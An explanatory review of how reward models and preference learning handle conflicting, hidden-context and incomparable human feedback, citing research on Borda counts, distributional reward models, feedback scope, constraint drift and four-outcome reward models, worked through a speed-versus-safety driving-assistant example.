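Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give a general account of labels that conflict for reasons the learner cannot see. They define hidden context as anything that affects the feedback but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, a fact only the annotator can observe, a passing error of judgment, or the objective the annotator had in mind. For the driving assistant, the hidden context is whether the user was thinking about speed or safety.

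Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry learning combines these contexts using a voting rule called the Borda count. An option's Borda count is the average probability that it beats an option from the set, counting a comparison with itself as one half. If the data cover all pairs equally often and the model can give each option any score, the learned scores rank the options by Borda count.

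The main step of the proof starts from the minimum of the loss, where the number of wins the model predicts for each option must match the number in the data, apart from a small correction if the designer penalises large scores. An option can have more predicted wins than another only if its score is higher, so the option with more actual wins gets the higher score.

Suppose the driving assistant's user compares every pair of trips, but thinks only about speed half the time and only about safety the other half. Each trip then wins half of its comparisons, so all three have a Borda count of 0.5. If the user thinks about speed three times as often as safety, the counts are 0.67 for B, 0.5 for C and 0.33 for A. Trip C stays at 0.5 whatever the mix, so it never has the highest count on its own, even though the user likes it best.

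The result also depends on which other trips are in the set, even when the user's opinion of A, B and C stays the same. With the equal mix, adding a trip marked (5, 5) moves trip C into first place with a count of 0.625, because C beats the new trip on both attributes while A and B each beat it on only one. If the added trip is marked (2, 8) instead, A beats it on both attributes and takes first place.

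A natural alternative is to rank options by expected utility, which here means their average value across contexts. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the following example to show that the two rules can disagree.

| Option | Value to the person | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 in 60% of contexts, 0 in the rest | 6 | 0.57 |
| Y | 3 in 90% of contexts, 1 in the rest | 2.8 | 0.60 |
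| Z | 2 in every context | 2 | 0.33 |

Option X has by far the highest average and wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. Bradley-Terry learning still ranks Y first because Y beats Z so reliably. The Borda count depends on how often an option wins, not by how much, so a large benefit in some contexts counts for little.

Ratings avoid this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a model trained on ratings by squared error learns the average value of each option. However, the average may not be what a single user wants. If the driving user rates each trip for speed half the time and for safety the other half, A, B and C all average 6. This average is the same as the equally weighted sum, so it also doesn't reflect the user's preference for C.

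### Learning a spread of scores

The same researchers propose distributional preference learning, in which the model gives each option a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, the model learns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for every option, and predicts that option a beats option b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide spread indicates that the option's value depends heavily on something the model cannot see. Unlike ordinary statistical uncertainty, it does not shrink to zero as data accumulate. The researchers also calculate r², the proportion of the variation in scores that visible differences between options explain. A low r² is a warning that hidden context matters.

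The researchers tested the method on Anthropic's collection of human comparisons between chatbot answers. People had judged some pairs by which answer was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. At first the reward models could infer the objective from the prompt, because most of the harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data according to the other objective. When GPT-3.5 used the same objective as the human annotator, the two agreed 63% of the time.

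The researchers then gave each reward model 187 pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which people write to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. A standard model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness labels in 3.7%, and one trained on both in 25.1%. Mixing the labels also lowered the distributional model's r² to 0.53, from 0.89 for helpfulness alone and 0.77 for harmlessness alone, so the method detected the mixture without data on which labels were for helpfulness and which for harmlessness.

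Learning a spread of scores did not help by itself. A version that learned probabilities for ten score levels rated the harmful answer higher in 32.1% of pairs when the researchers ranked answers by average score, which is worse than the standard model. When they ranked answers by the bottom 1% of the range, the figure fell to 13.4%, and accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons stayed at 66.2%. The 2023 experiment used a 7-billion-parameter language model, so the rates are weak evidence about current chatbots, but a single score blends two objectives in the same way regardless of model size.

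The driving user who thinks about one attribute at a time values trips A and B at either 3 or 9, and trip C always at 6. A cautious assistant that knew this would choose C, but it could not learn this from comparisons among the three trips, because every pair splits evenly and any spread of scores fits those results. Adding the (5, 5) trip would help, since C always beats it while A and B beat it only half the time.

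A cautious rule can also choose badly when the trade-off is unknown. For example, ranking trips by their worst attribute puts one marked (5, 5) above one marked (4, 10), even though the user's satisfaction would be 25 with the first and 40 with the second.

### Why more data does not settle it

A large enough dataset can sometimes average out conflicting labels as noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, Bradley-Terry learning ranks options by their average value if hidden context adds independent random errors with the same distribution to every option's value. This describes a distracted user who sometimes misjudges trips, but not a user who switches between thinking about speed and thinking about safety, because attention to safety raises the value of A and lowers the value of B at the same time.

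The researchers also prove that no method can always rank options by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In their proof, option a is always worth 0. In one scenario, option b is worth 3 half the time and −1 the other half, so its average is 1. In the other scenario, b is worth 1 half the time and −3 the other half, so its average is −1. People pick b exactly half the time in both scenarios. A learner could therefore estimate this proportion very precisely from a million comparisons and still be unable to determine which option is better on average.

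A different kind of data can help where more of the same kind cannot. Recording which attribute each remark concerned would make the hidden context visible, and the original prompts in the jailbreak experiment revealed the objective in the same way. Ratings could distinguish the two scenarios because they show how much better or worse b is. For the driving assistant, a single considered choice between C and A is more informative than any number of further complaints about A.

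### Remarks that spread beyond their scope

Feedback also has a scope, the situations the user means it to apply to, and a learner that ignores this scope can create another contradiction. If the user says "too slow" on a dry motorway and "too risky" on an icy lane, the assistant can follow both remarks without compromise. They conflict only if it stores them without the road conditions, as "drive faster" and "drive more safely".

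Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues (2024), in *RLVF*, studied this problem in chatbots. One of their examples is the instruction "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss", which a model may wrongly extend to other messages. Their method, C3PO, turns one such sentence into training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 lists types of request to which the remark might apply, and writes example requests of each type.
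2. GPT-4 also writes near misses, which resemble those requests but call for no change. A random sample of unrelated requests comes from an existing dataset.
3. The chatbot answers all the requests. Where the remark applies, it also revises its answer to comply.
4. Training teaches the chatbot to prefer the revised answers where the remark applies, and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

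The researchers tested C3PO on 100 remarks, writing half and generating the other half with GPT-4. They used GPT-4 to judge most of the results and simple rules for the rest. The first column below shows how much better the chatbot followed the remark where it applied, and the second shows how much its behaviour changed where the remark did not apply.

| Method | Improvement where the remark applies | Change where it does not |
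|---|---|---|
| Put the remark in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Also ask the chatbot to reason about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Train it to imitate the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Train it to prefer the revised answers, with no other examples | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

When a model was trained only on cases where the remark applied, its behaviour changed more where the remark didn't apply than where it did. C3PO had far less of this spillover, with some loss of compliance. However, GPT-4 labelled where each remark applied, and no user checked the labels. "No emojis to my boss" includes its scope, but a passenger who says "too slow" doesn't indicate whether the complaint covers icy roads.

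Stephan and colleagues also trained on remarks separately and then added the resulting parameter changes together in one model. Across ten pairs of remarks, the combined model followed both almost as well as separate models followed each one. This is encouraging for remarks about different things, but it does not show what would happen when two remarks conflict on the same request.

*RLVF* still converts each remark into preferences between answers. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, keep the remark as text. They point out that a correct but wordy answer and a compact one full of typos might both score 0.8, which hides what was wrong with each. Their model learns to reproduce answers given the request and the critique each one received. In later use, the model receives a favourable critique along with the request and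 produces an answer likely to deserve it.

On a set of mathematics tests, this approach averaged 38.7% accuracy, compared with 38.4% for a strong method that used numerical scores. GPT-5-nano wrote all the critiques, so this was not a test of human feedback. When favourable critiques praised conciseness, the model's answers kept getting shorter and training became unstable, until the researchers removed remarks about length.

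Keeping the feedback as text avoids having to combine "too slow" and "too risky" into one number during training. The trade-off still has to be settled when the assistant is in use, because someone has to write the favourable critique. A request for a "fast and safe" trip doesn't specify how much of each to give up.

Later research has moved further towards keeping feedback in words. The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) orders training methods by how much of a remark they discard, from those that keep the full critique to those that reduce it to a single number. It warns that a model trained on full critiques may learn to follow mistaken ones. *More Than a Score* (2026) describes recent methods that combine written critiques with numerical rewards, so that the critique helps the model find better answers to learn from. *Learning What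 to Keep* (2026) addresses scope directly, using simulated feedback that mixes lasting preferences, such as a preferred length, with requirements that matter only for the current request.

### Experiments with conflicting labels

Li and colleagues measured the effect of conflict by varying its frequency in the training data. They used two datasets in which annotators had judged the same pairs of answers on more than one objective, choosing helpfulness and harmlessness for one dataset and correctness and verbosity for the other. They drew training sets of equal size from each dataset, in which the two objectives favoured different answers in 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs. They then trained models for a range of weights on the two objectives.

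Performance fell on both objectives as the share of conflicting pairs rose, with both training methods the researchers tried. One method trains a separate model for each objective and averages their parameters. When 90% of pairs conflicted, its results were close to those of the original model. The losses were larger for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. Such conflict is common in practice. In the first dataset, the more helpful answer was the less harmless one in 53.8% of pairs. In the second, the preferred answer differed between at least two objectives in 11.9% to 17.9% of pairs, depending on how many objectives the researchers counted.

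The training methods were told which objective each label belonged to, so hidden context cannot explain the decline. When two answers each win on one objective, the pair can teach a model to do well on either objective, but it contains no example of doing well on both. Li and colleagues therefore have the model generate a new answer that beats both originals on every objective, and train on that. This works if the original answers were worse than they had to be. For trips A and B, the new trip would have to score above 9 on both speed and safety, which may not be possible on that road. Trip C would not qualify, because it is less safe than A and slower than B.

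Discarding the conflicting pairs may be a simpler option. In *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found explicit conflicts in nearly 30% of the samples in UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated answers on several aspects. One model did all the rating, so these conflicts do not come from differences between people. Zhang and colleagues attribute them mainly to poor data quality and keep the pairs on which the aspects agree most. Training on a 30% subset chosen this way gave better results than training on the full dataset.

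That evidence supports discarding conflicts that come from careless labels, but not those that come from genuine trade-offs. If the driving assistant kept only the pairs on which speed and safety agree, one trip in each pair would be both faster and safer, so the assistant could not learn how much safety the user would give up for speed. Similarly, Li and colleagues found that reducing the share of conflicting pairs generally narrowed the range of behaviour they could obtain by changing the weights.

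A study from November 2026 measured what happens to an attribute that the preference labels ignore. Liu and Yan (2026), in *When Scores Conflict with Preferences*, combined ordinary preference pairs with a separate measure of something else, such as length or correctness. They call a pair conflicting if the preferred answer does worse on the separate measure, and matching otherwise. Conflicting pairs push the model towards answers that do worse on that measure, and matching pairs push it back. To predict the outcome before training, they calculate

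ratio = total advantage of the preferred answers in matching pairs / total disadvantage of the preferred answers in conflicting pairs.

Suppose 40 matching pairs favour answers 9 characters shorter on average, and 60 conflicting pairs favour answers 10 characters longer. The ratio of total shortening to total lengthening is 360/600, or 0.6. A ratio below 1 predicts that answers will get longer, which Liu and Yan call constraint drift. They compared training on all pairs with training on matching pairs only.

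| Dataset | Source of the preference labels | Separate measure | Conflicting pairs | Drift, matching pairs only | Drift, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Many people | Length in characters | 57% | −46 | +20 |
| TL;DR | Many people | Length in characters | 58% | −5.1 | +1.0 |
| ARC | A reward model | Chance of a wrong answer | 58% | −0.116 | +0.019 |
| GSM8K | Amount of explanation | Chance of a wrong answer | 71% | −0.138 | +0.059 |
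| Math-Calc | Density of calculations | Chance of a wrong answer | 56% | −0.136 | +0.026 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Many people | Cost based on a safety score | 2.5% | −0.004 | −0.003 |

In the first five datasets, training on all pairs made the separate measure worse, and drift increased steadily with the weight on conflicting pairs. In the sixth, where conflict was rare, the measure barely moved. The ratio predicted the direction correctly every time. None of the labels came from a single person, and in two datasets the researchers built the preference from a property of the text, so the experiment provides evidence about training but little evidence about how people weigh explanation against correctness.

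The direction of the drift is more certain than its size. For HelpSteer2, Liu and Yan report an increase of 20 characters from standard training in this experiment and 59 in their comparison with other methods. They also measured drift on the answers in the training pairs, not on newly generated text.

Removing the conflicting pairs stopped the drift, but on four of the datasets it preserved only 7% to 41% of the improvement in matching people's or the labelling rule's preferences. On TL;DR, the model matched those preferences less well after training than before. Liu and Yan instead reduce the weight of the conflicting pairs by an amount based on the ratio. This requires a score for the neglected attribute, so the designer must already know what the preference labels leave out.

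### An attribute missing from the reward

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model a person who cares about several attributes and a system that maximises a reward that rises with only some of them. Improving one attribute uses resources that could have gone to another. They prove that if the system's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the reward ends up at its minimum.

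The reasoning is that as long as the system can exchange some of a missing attribute for more of a rewarded one, it can get a higher reward, so it has not yet reached the final state. A second theorem gives conditions under which the person's satisfaction falls below any level chosen in advance, if the minimum of the missing attribute is low enough.

Suppose the driving assistant is rewarded only for speed and can choose any trip whose speed and safety add up to 12, as they do for A, B and C. It starts at trip A and raises speed one point at a time. The incomplete reward works well at first, and the user's satisfaction rises from 27 to 32, 35 and then 36 at trip C. But the reward keeps rising with speed, so the assistant continues past C, and satisfaction falls to 35, 32 and 27. When speed reaches its maximum of 10, safety is down to 2 and satisfaction is 20, lower than at trip A.

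The labels behind such a reward can all be consistent with each other. If the assistant had only offered trips like A, the user would only have said "too slow". A reward for speed would fit every remark, and the training loss would not reveal the drop from 36 to 20.

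## Indifference, indecision and options that cannot be ranked

Most of the methods described so far make the user pick one of two options. Someone who hesitates between trips A and B still has to pick one, so the training data may contain a preference the person does not have.

### Four answers to one question

A person comparing two trips can find the first better, the second better, or the two equally good. If none of these holds, the trips are incomparable for that person. Economists define all four answers with a single relation, "at least as good as". Two trips are equally good if each is at least as good as the other, and incomparable if neither is.

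When a person comparing two trips says "I can't choose", it could mean that the trips are equally good or that they are incomparable. The small-improvement test helps distinguish the two cases. The assistant makes one trip slightly better, in a way the person clearly prefers, and asks again. If the trips were equally good, the improvement breaks the tie. If they were incomparable, the person may still be unable to choose.

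The user in the running example is indifferent between trips A and B because both give a satisfaction of 27. Raising the speed of A from 3 to 4 gives a trip marked (4, 9) with a satisfaction of 36, so the user picks it over B.

Suppose a passenger has not decided how much speed matters. They score every trip twice, once counting speed double and once counting safety double, and prefer one trip to another only if it scores higher both times.

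| Trip | Score with speed counted double | Score with safety counted double |
|---|---|---|
| A (3, 9) | 15 | 21 |
| Improved A (4, 9) | 17 | 22 |
| Much improved A (7, 9) | 23 | 25 |
| B (9, 3) | 21 | 15 |

The undecided passenger cannot rank A against B. They prefer (4, 9) to A, yet they cannot rank (4, 9) against B either. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, so the two must be incomparable. A large enough improvement does let the passenger choose. They prefer (7, 9) to B, even though (7, 9) is slower than B and so does not dominate it.

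The test can mislead if the improvement is too small to notice, because an indifferent user would then also fail to choose. The assistant should therefore check that the user prefers the improved trip to the original.

If the assistant assumes a weighted sum, a user's answer of "equally good" fixes the weight on speed at exactly 0.5, while "incomparable" suggests that the user is willing to consider a range of weights, some above 0.5 and some below.

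Eliaz and Ok (2006) argue in *Indifference or indecisiveness* that choices can also reveal the difference. If the assistant offers A, B and (4, 9) together, the indifferent user always takes (4, 9). The undecided passenger might take (4, 9) or B but never A, although they would accept either A or B if offered only those two. This pattern violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, the usual consistency rule for choices. Eliaz and Ok replace that axiom with a weaker one that permits incomplete preferences.

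A user who picks A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday may be indifferent, but the reversal is weak evidence of that. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes Davidson and Marschak's 1959 warning that treating every such reversal as indifference would "probably make indifference all-pervasive".

### Missing facts and conflicting attributes

A passenger may be unable to compare two trips because they don't know whether one of the roads is icy, which a weather report could settle. Another passenger may know everything relevant about both trips and still be unable to weigh the time saved against the risk. Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, make a similar distinction between indecisiveness in beliefs and indecisiveness in tastes. An assistant can often find out which kind it faces by supplying the missing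 fact and asking again.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) lists further reasons for indecision. The options may be too similar, all unappealing or all attractive, or each may have good and bad attributes. People may also prefer not to take responsibility for a moral decision. The paper turns several of these explanations into formulas that score each answer, including "undecided", and makes the probability of an answer proportional to e raised to its score.

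Their formulas make different predictions about trips A and C. With a threshold of 0, "undecided" scores 0 in both. If indecision comes from similarity, the score for picking a trip is its lead in overall value. The user in the running example values C at 36 and A at 27, so C scores 9 and A scores −9, and the formula predicts that the user will almost always pick C. If indecision comes from conflict, the score for picking a trip is its smallest advantage on any attribute. Each trip is 3 points worse than the other on some attribute, so both score −3, and the predicted chance of indecision is 1 / (1 + 2e^−3), or about 91%. If the user readily picks C over A, then conflict between attributes is not enough to make this user undecided.

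### The completeness axiom

Under the completeness axiom, at least one of any two options is at least as good as the other, so no two options are incomparable. Standard utility theory combines this axiom with transitivity and two axioms about gambles to derive a single function that gives each option a number and each gamble the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' numbers. A reward model with one score per option also rules out incomparability.

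Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, considered completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms of utility theory. People violate the others too, he argued, but completeness is hard to accept even as an ideal. Some comparisons concern situations that a person will never face, and others are too complex for an honest judgment. A person may also have only a rough preference. Aumann's example is someone who prefers cocoa to a gamble with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the gamble when those chances are reversed, but will not name the exact odds at which the gamble and the cocoa are equally good. Similarly, a passenger may know that they would give up one point of safety for three of speed, but not three points of safety for one of speed, without having an exact rate in between.

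Aumann showed that much of utility theory still holds without the completeness axiom. There is still a function that gives the preferred option the higher score, but a higher score no longer implies a preference. For the undecided passenger, speed plus safety is such a function. It gives (4, 9) a score of 13 and B a score of 12, although the passenger ranks neither above the other. An assistant would therefore be wrong to infer from the one-point difference that the passenger prefers (4, 9). Aumann (1964) corrected one of the theorems, which requires either preferences defined by a finite number of linear functions or a stronger continuity assumption.

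### Several utility functions at once

*Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001) avoids the false ranking by using a set of utility functions. One option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high a score. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok prove that such a set exists for any incomplete preference that satisfies the other standard axioms, under a technical condition on the possible outcomes. The two scores in the table above form such a set.

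The size of the set determines how much the person can rank. A set with one function gives a complete ranking. If the set has one function that counts only speed and another that counts only safety, the person can rank two trips only when one dominates the other. The undecided passenger falls between these extremes.

Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, lists several things such a set could represent, including uncertainty about one's own tastes, several "selves" with different priorities, and an outside observer's incomplete knowledge of the person. The last resembles Lazzati and Metelli's feasible set, where a range of weights describes what the assistant does not know. The mathematics is nearly the same, which raises the question of whether incomparability is just ignorance.

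### Two objections to incomplete preferences

Some critics think the user has an exact trade-off rate but hasn't worked out what it is. The small-improvement test cannot rule this out, because someone who doesn't know whether A or B is better for them will usually be just as unsure when A is slightly improved.

One reply is that people's answers vary systematically with how the question is asked. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) cites an experiment with two options that differed on two criteria. When 104 subjects chose between the options, 48% took the first. Another 170 subjects instead stated what value would make the options equal, a method called matching, and only 12% of them favoured the first option. If everyone had an exact rate for trading one criterion against the other and merely reported it imperfectly, both questions should have given similar results,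 unless one of them introduced its own bias. The groups contained different people, so the experiment doesn't show that any individual reversed a preference.

Both views lead a learning system to keep a range of weights, but they differ about whether the range will shrink if the user reflects or takes a few more trips.

The other objection is that incomplete preferences can leave a person worse off. Suppose the undecided passenger has booked (4, 9), and a company offers to swap it for B. They don't consider B worse, so they accept. The company then offers to swap B for A. They don't consider A worse than B, so they accept again. They now have A, which is worse than the trip they started with.

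The passenger can avoid the loss by remembering (4, 9) and refusing any trip worse than one they have given up. Critics answer that a passenger who keeps B and refuses A acts as if speed counted double, and so might as well have had a complete ranking. But the same passenger could have declined the first swap, as if safety counted double. Each sequence of choices fits a utility function, but the company can't use any single function in the set to predict which sequence the passenger will follow. An assistant that acts on someone's behalf should therefore keep track of earlier options, because even when neither option in a swap is better, the person can end up with something worse than they gave up earlier.

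### How people answer when they need not choose

*On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2021) reports an experiment in which 138 people chose from 50 menus of two to four items. Each item was a pair of gift cards worth £20 in total, and people could tick more than one item on a menu. At the end they received an item from one randomly selected menu. Anyone who had ticked everything on that menu got a random item from it, and anyone who took an item they had not ticked lost some of their cash payment.

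People ticked both items in 16% of the two-item menus. For 100 participants, removing at most 15 of the 50 decisions made the rest consistent with a complete ranking. Of those 100, 83% appeared to value at least two different items equally. The experiment offered no separate way to say that two items were incomparable. Someone who couldn't rank them might also have ticked both, so the figures for indifference may include some indecision.

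In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) compared people who had to choose with people who could put off choosing. Those who could defer made more consistent choices. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences fitted better for most of the deferring subjects whose behaviour did not fit a complete ranking. In that model, a person chooses an option if it is at least as good as all the others, and defers if no option is.

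McElfresh and colleagues measured how people's answers change when they are allowed to be undecided. They asked which of two patients should receive a kidney, describing each patient by age, alcohol consumption and number of young dependants. One group of 60 people had to choose a patient in all 15 questions, while another group of 62 could also answer "flip a coin". The second group gave that answer in 275 of 930 cases (30%). These totals pool many people, so they are evidence about how to treat undecided answers, not about any individual's preferences.

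| Treatment of undecided answers | Share of votes for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Force a choice | 83% |
| Allow indecision, then discard those answers | 89% |
| Allow indecision, then count half a vote for each patient | 77% |

If people flip a coin only when the patients seem equal, all three shares should be about the same. McElfresh and colleagues rejected that hypothesis for both ways of handling the undecided answers. If the two groups had similar opinions, the figures imply that people who would have preferred to flip a coin picked the more popular patient about 71% of the time when they had to choose. So an undecided person may still lean one way.

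A more recent experiment on choice under uncertainty, *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), found incomplete preferences together with intransitive ones. Dubra and colleagues' set of utility functions cannot represent a cycle of strict preferences, because a relation that requires every function to agree is transitive. Some models allow both incompleteness and intransitivity, but nobody had yet put one into the standard form for risky choices and tested it on data.

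### A reward model with four outcomes

Drago and colleagues build incomparability into the reward model. Each option gets several utilities, one for each objective, such as speed or safety. For any two options, the model takes the difference on each objective and calculates four scores:

- first better = half the sum of the differences
- second better = minus half the sum of the differences
- equally good = α
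- incomparable = γ × spread + β

The spread measures how far apart the differences are from each other. With two objectives, it is the gap between the two differences divided by √2. The parameter α sets how readily the person calls options equal, β how readily they call them incomparable, and γ how sensitive they are to conflict. The probability of each answer is

e^(its score) / (sum of e^score over all four answers).

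With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, this model becomes an older extension of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. If it also has no ties, it becomes the Bradley-Terry model.

To compare A with B, take the attribute scores as utilities and set γ to 0.5, α to 1 and β to 0. Trip A is 6 points slower and 6 points safer, so the differences are −6 and 6. They sum to 0, so "A better" and "B better" both score 0. The differences are 12 apart, so their spread is 12/√2, or 8.49, and "incomparable" scores 4.24. Raising e to the four scores gives 1, 1, 2.72 and 69.6, which add up to 74.3. The chance that the person calls the trips incomparable is 69.6 / 74.3, or about 94%.

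| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equally good | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1% | 1% | 4% | 94% |
| C and A | 8% | 8% | 21% | 64% |
| C and (5, 5) | 40% | 5% | 40% | 15% |
| (9, 9) and C | 84% | under 1% | 11% | 4% |

The model gives sensible results when one trip dominates the other, but it is wrong about the user in the running example, who regards A and B as equally good and prefers C to A. The error comes from using raw attribute scores as utilities. If the assistant used their logarithms, the sum would be the logarithm of speed times safety, which ranks C first. More generally, in the model, a conflict between attributes is a reason not to choose, but a user with a settled trade-off can resolve such conflicts.

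The spread also grows when one objective improves much more than another, even if neither gets worse, a flaw that Drago and colleagues acknowledge. With γ at 1, a trip that is 4 points faster and equally safe scores 2 for "better" and 2.83 for "incomparable", although it dominates the alternative. With two objectives, keeping γ below about 0.71 prevents this. With three, γ must lie between about 0.31 and 0.61, and with four or more, no value meets all the researchers' requirements.

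### Why fitting the model is hard

Training lowers the log loss, as in the Bradley-Terry model. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so moving steadily downhill leads to the lowest point. Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model of this kind can have a loss that is convex in the utility differences for every answer.

In the example, suppose the user has called two trips incomparable. The loss is 0.07 if the differences between the trips are (6, −6) or (−6, 6). Halfway between these points, at (0, 0), the trips are identical, so "incomparable" is unlikely and the loss is 1.74. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex function cannot be higher at the midpoint than at both endpoints.

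The general proof follows a line from one extreme conflict, through equality, to the opposite conflict:

1. "Incomparable" must be the likeliest of the four answers at both ends, so its probability there is above 1/4 and its loss stays finite.
2. A convex function with finite limits at both ends of a line is constant, so the probability of "incomparable" must be the same everywhere on the line.
3. "Equally good" must be the likeliest answer in the middle. Convexity then forces its probability to fall to zero at both ends, because otherwise it could not be higher in the middle than at the ends.
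4. The two preference answers must share what remains at the ends, and neither can be likelier than "incomparable". Each therefore keeps a positive probability and, like "incomparable", must be constant.
5. With three answers constant, the fourth must be constant as well. "Equally good" is then zero everywhere, which contradicts step 3.

Training may therefore settle in a local minimum that is not the global one. Drago and colleagues' bound on the resulting error includes a term that grows with the share of incomparable answers and does not shrink with more data. For two objectives, their method avoids local minima by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they have no efficient method for three.

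Bianconi (2025), in *Multi-Dimensional Reward Learning from Preference Feedback*, studied earlier versions of the model and found the difficulty mild in a small simulation. Ten training runs on 44,850 pairs ended with total losses between 5,201.8 and 5,204.7, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that any run found the lowest point. Bianconi also tried a convex version that gives "incomparable" a constant score. This version amounts to the Bradley-Terry model with ties, so it cannot distinguish conflict from equality. It also matched the simulated answers much less closely.

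### What the answers can identify

The four-outcome model uses only the sum and the spread of the differences, which limits what can be learned from any number of answers. The sum is fully identifiable, but the size of the conflict is not, because doubling γ and halving the spread leaves every prediction the same. Drago and colleagues therefore fix γ at a value at least as high as they expect the true one to be.

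With two objectives, a sum and a spread determine the two differences but not which difference belongs to which objective. The assistant could learn that two objectives conflict in trips A and B without learning which is speed and which is safety. The designer could then settle this with a single label.

The ambiguity is much worse with three objectives. Differences of (7, −7, 0) and (5, 3, −8) both add up to 0 and have the same spread, but they describe different conflicts. In the first, two objectives conflict and the options are equal on the third. In the second, two objectives both conflict with the third. Infinitely many sets of learned objectives, each a rotation of the true ones, give the same predictions for every pair of options. The same holds for four or more objectives.

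Some results carry over to the policies, or rules of behaviour, that a system learns from these utilities. If the model matches the person's answers exactly, the policy that maximises the plain sum of the learned objectives also maximises the plain sum of the true ones. The guarantees for other weights depend on the number of objectives:

- With two, any positive weights on the learned objectives give a policy on the true Pareto front.
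- With three, the same holds for weights close to equal. For other weights, no alternative policy can improve all three objectives at once by more than a quarter of the largest range of any objective.
- With four or more, the guarantee covers only weights close to equal.

The method may still miss part of the front. If the designer sets γ at twice its true value, learned weights from 0 to 1 cover true weights only from 0.25 to 0.75. The system would then never search for the best trip for someone who puts 0.9 of the weight on speed.

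The evidence for the model is almost entirely mathematical. The paper's one test used a 5 × 5 grid, 5,000 comparisons per run and a simulated expert who followed the model exactly, with the same parameter values as in the example above. The learner was given the true γ. It recovered the objectives well when there were two, but when there were three, it wrongly assigned part of the penalty for going near obstacles to the other two, as the theory predicts. Drago and colleagues did not test the method with people, and they left experts who deviate from the model for later work. They also did not test whether policies learned from incomparable answers suit a user better than policies learned without them. The method requires the designer to know the number of objectives in advance.

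### Forcing, tying, discarding and "I do not know"

Most systems use simpler treatments. Suppose the undecided passenger hesitates between A and B.

| Treatment | What the data contain | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Force a choice | A or B wins | A preference that may be arbitrary or a slight leaning |
| Record a tie | Half a win for each | A and B have equal scores |
| Discard the pair | Nothing | Nothing about A against B |
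| Accept "I do not know" | A separate answer | The passenger could not or would not choose, for an unknown reason |

Forcing a choice keeps the data simple, but if the passenger picks at random, repeated questions push the scores of A and B together, as indifference would. Mikkola, Todorović and colleagues (2020), in *Projective Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, consider a user who should say "I do not know" but gives an arbitrary answer instead. Their system keeps a probability distribution over possible utility functions, so inconsistent answers leave it uncertain about the attribute. This is safer than keeping a single score, but the system cannot distinguish an incomparable pair from careless answers.

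Ties work well for indifference. Drago and colleagues cite research showing that language models can learn from tied pairs without losing performance if the training formula accounts for ties, whereas tied pairs reduce performance in standard direct preference optimization. But ties create a new contradiction when options are incomparable. The undecided passenger would give three answers: a tie between A and B, a tie between (4, 9) and B, and a preference for (4, 9) over A. No set of scores fits all three. If the designer counts each tie as half a win for both sides, Bradley-Terry training gives a 68% chance that the passenger picks (4, 9) over B, a preference they do not have.

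Discarding the pair avoids false labels, and Drago and colleagues describe it as the most common approach. But it also removes the comparisons in which attributes conflict most, and nothing then prevents the model from scoring A much higher than B. In the kidney experiment, discarding undecided answers produced a larger apparent majority than requiring everyone to choose.

An "I do not know" button records that the user hesitated, but not whether the cause was missing facts, equal value, conflict or reluctance to decide. A follow-up question can separate some of these. If the passenger asks about ice, the assistant can supply the forecast. If they know the facts, it can offer (4, 9) in place of A and see whether that settles the choice. Mikkola and colleagues suggest that a system could also learn where a user's answers become unreliable and avoid asking there, though they leave the method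 to future research. This would save the user some effort, but for trips such as A and B it would also keep the assistant from asking about the trade-off it needs to understand.

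## Separate scores for each attribute and ways to combine them

The driving assistant's training labels cancelled out because "too slow" and "too risky" both trained the same score. A designer can avoid this by giving each trip one score for speed and another for safety, and using each remark to train only the score it concerns.

### Training only on what the user mentioned

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, trained a reward model on 569,000 examples covering 19 attributes, such as helpfulness and coherence. Each example has ratings for only some of the attributes, and their masked loss ignores the rest:

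loss = (m₁e₁² + m₂e₂² + …) / (m₁ + m₂ + …).

Here eₖ is the model's error on attribute k, and mₖ is 1 if the example has a rating for that attribute and 0 if it doesn't.

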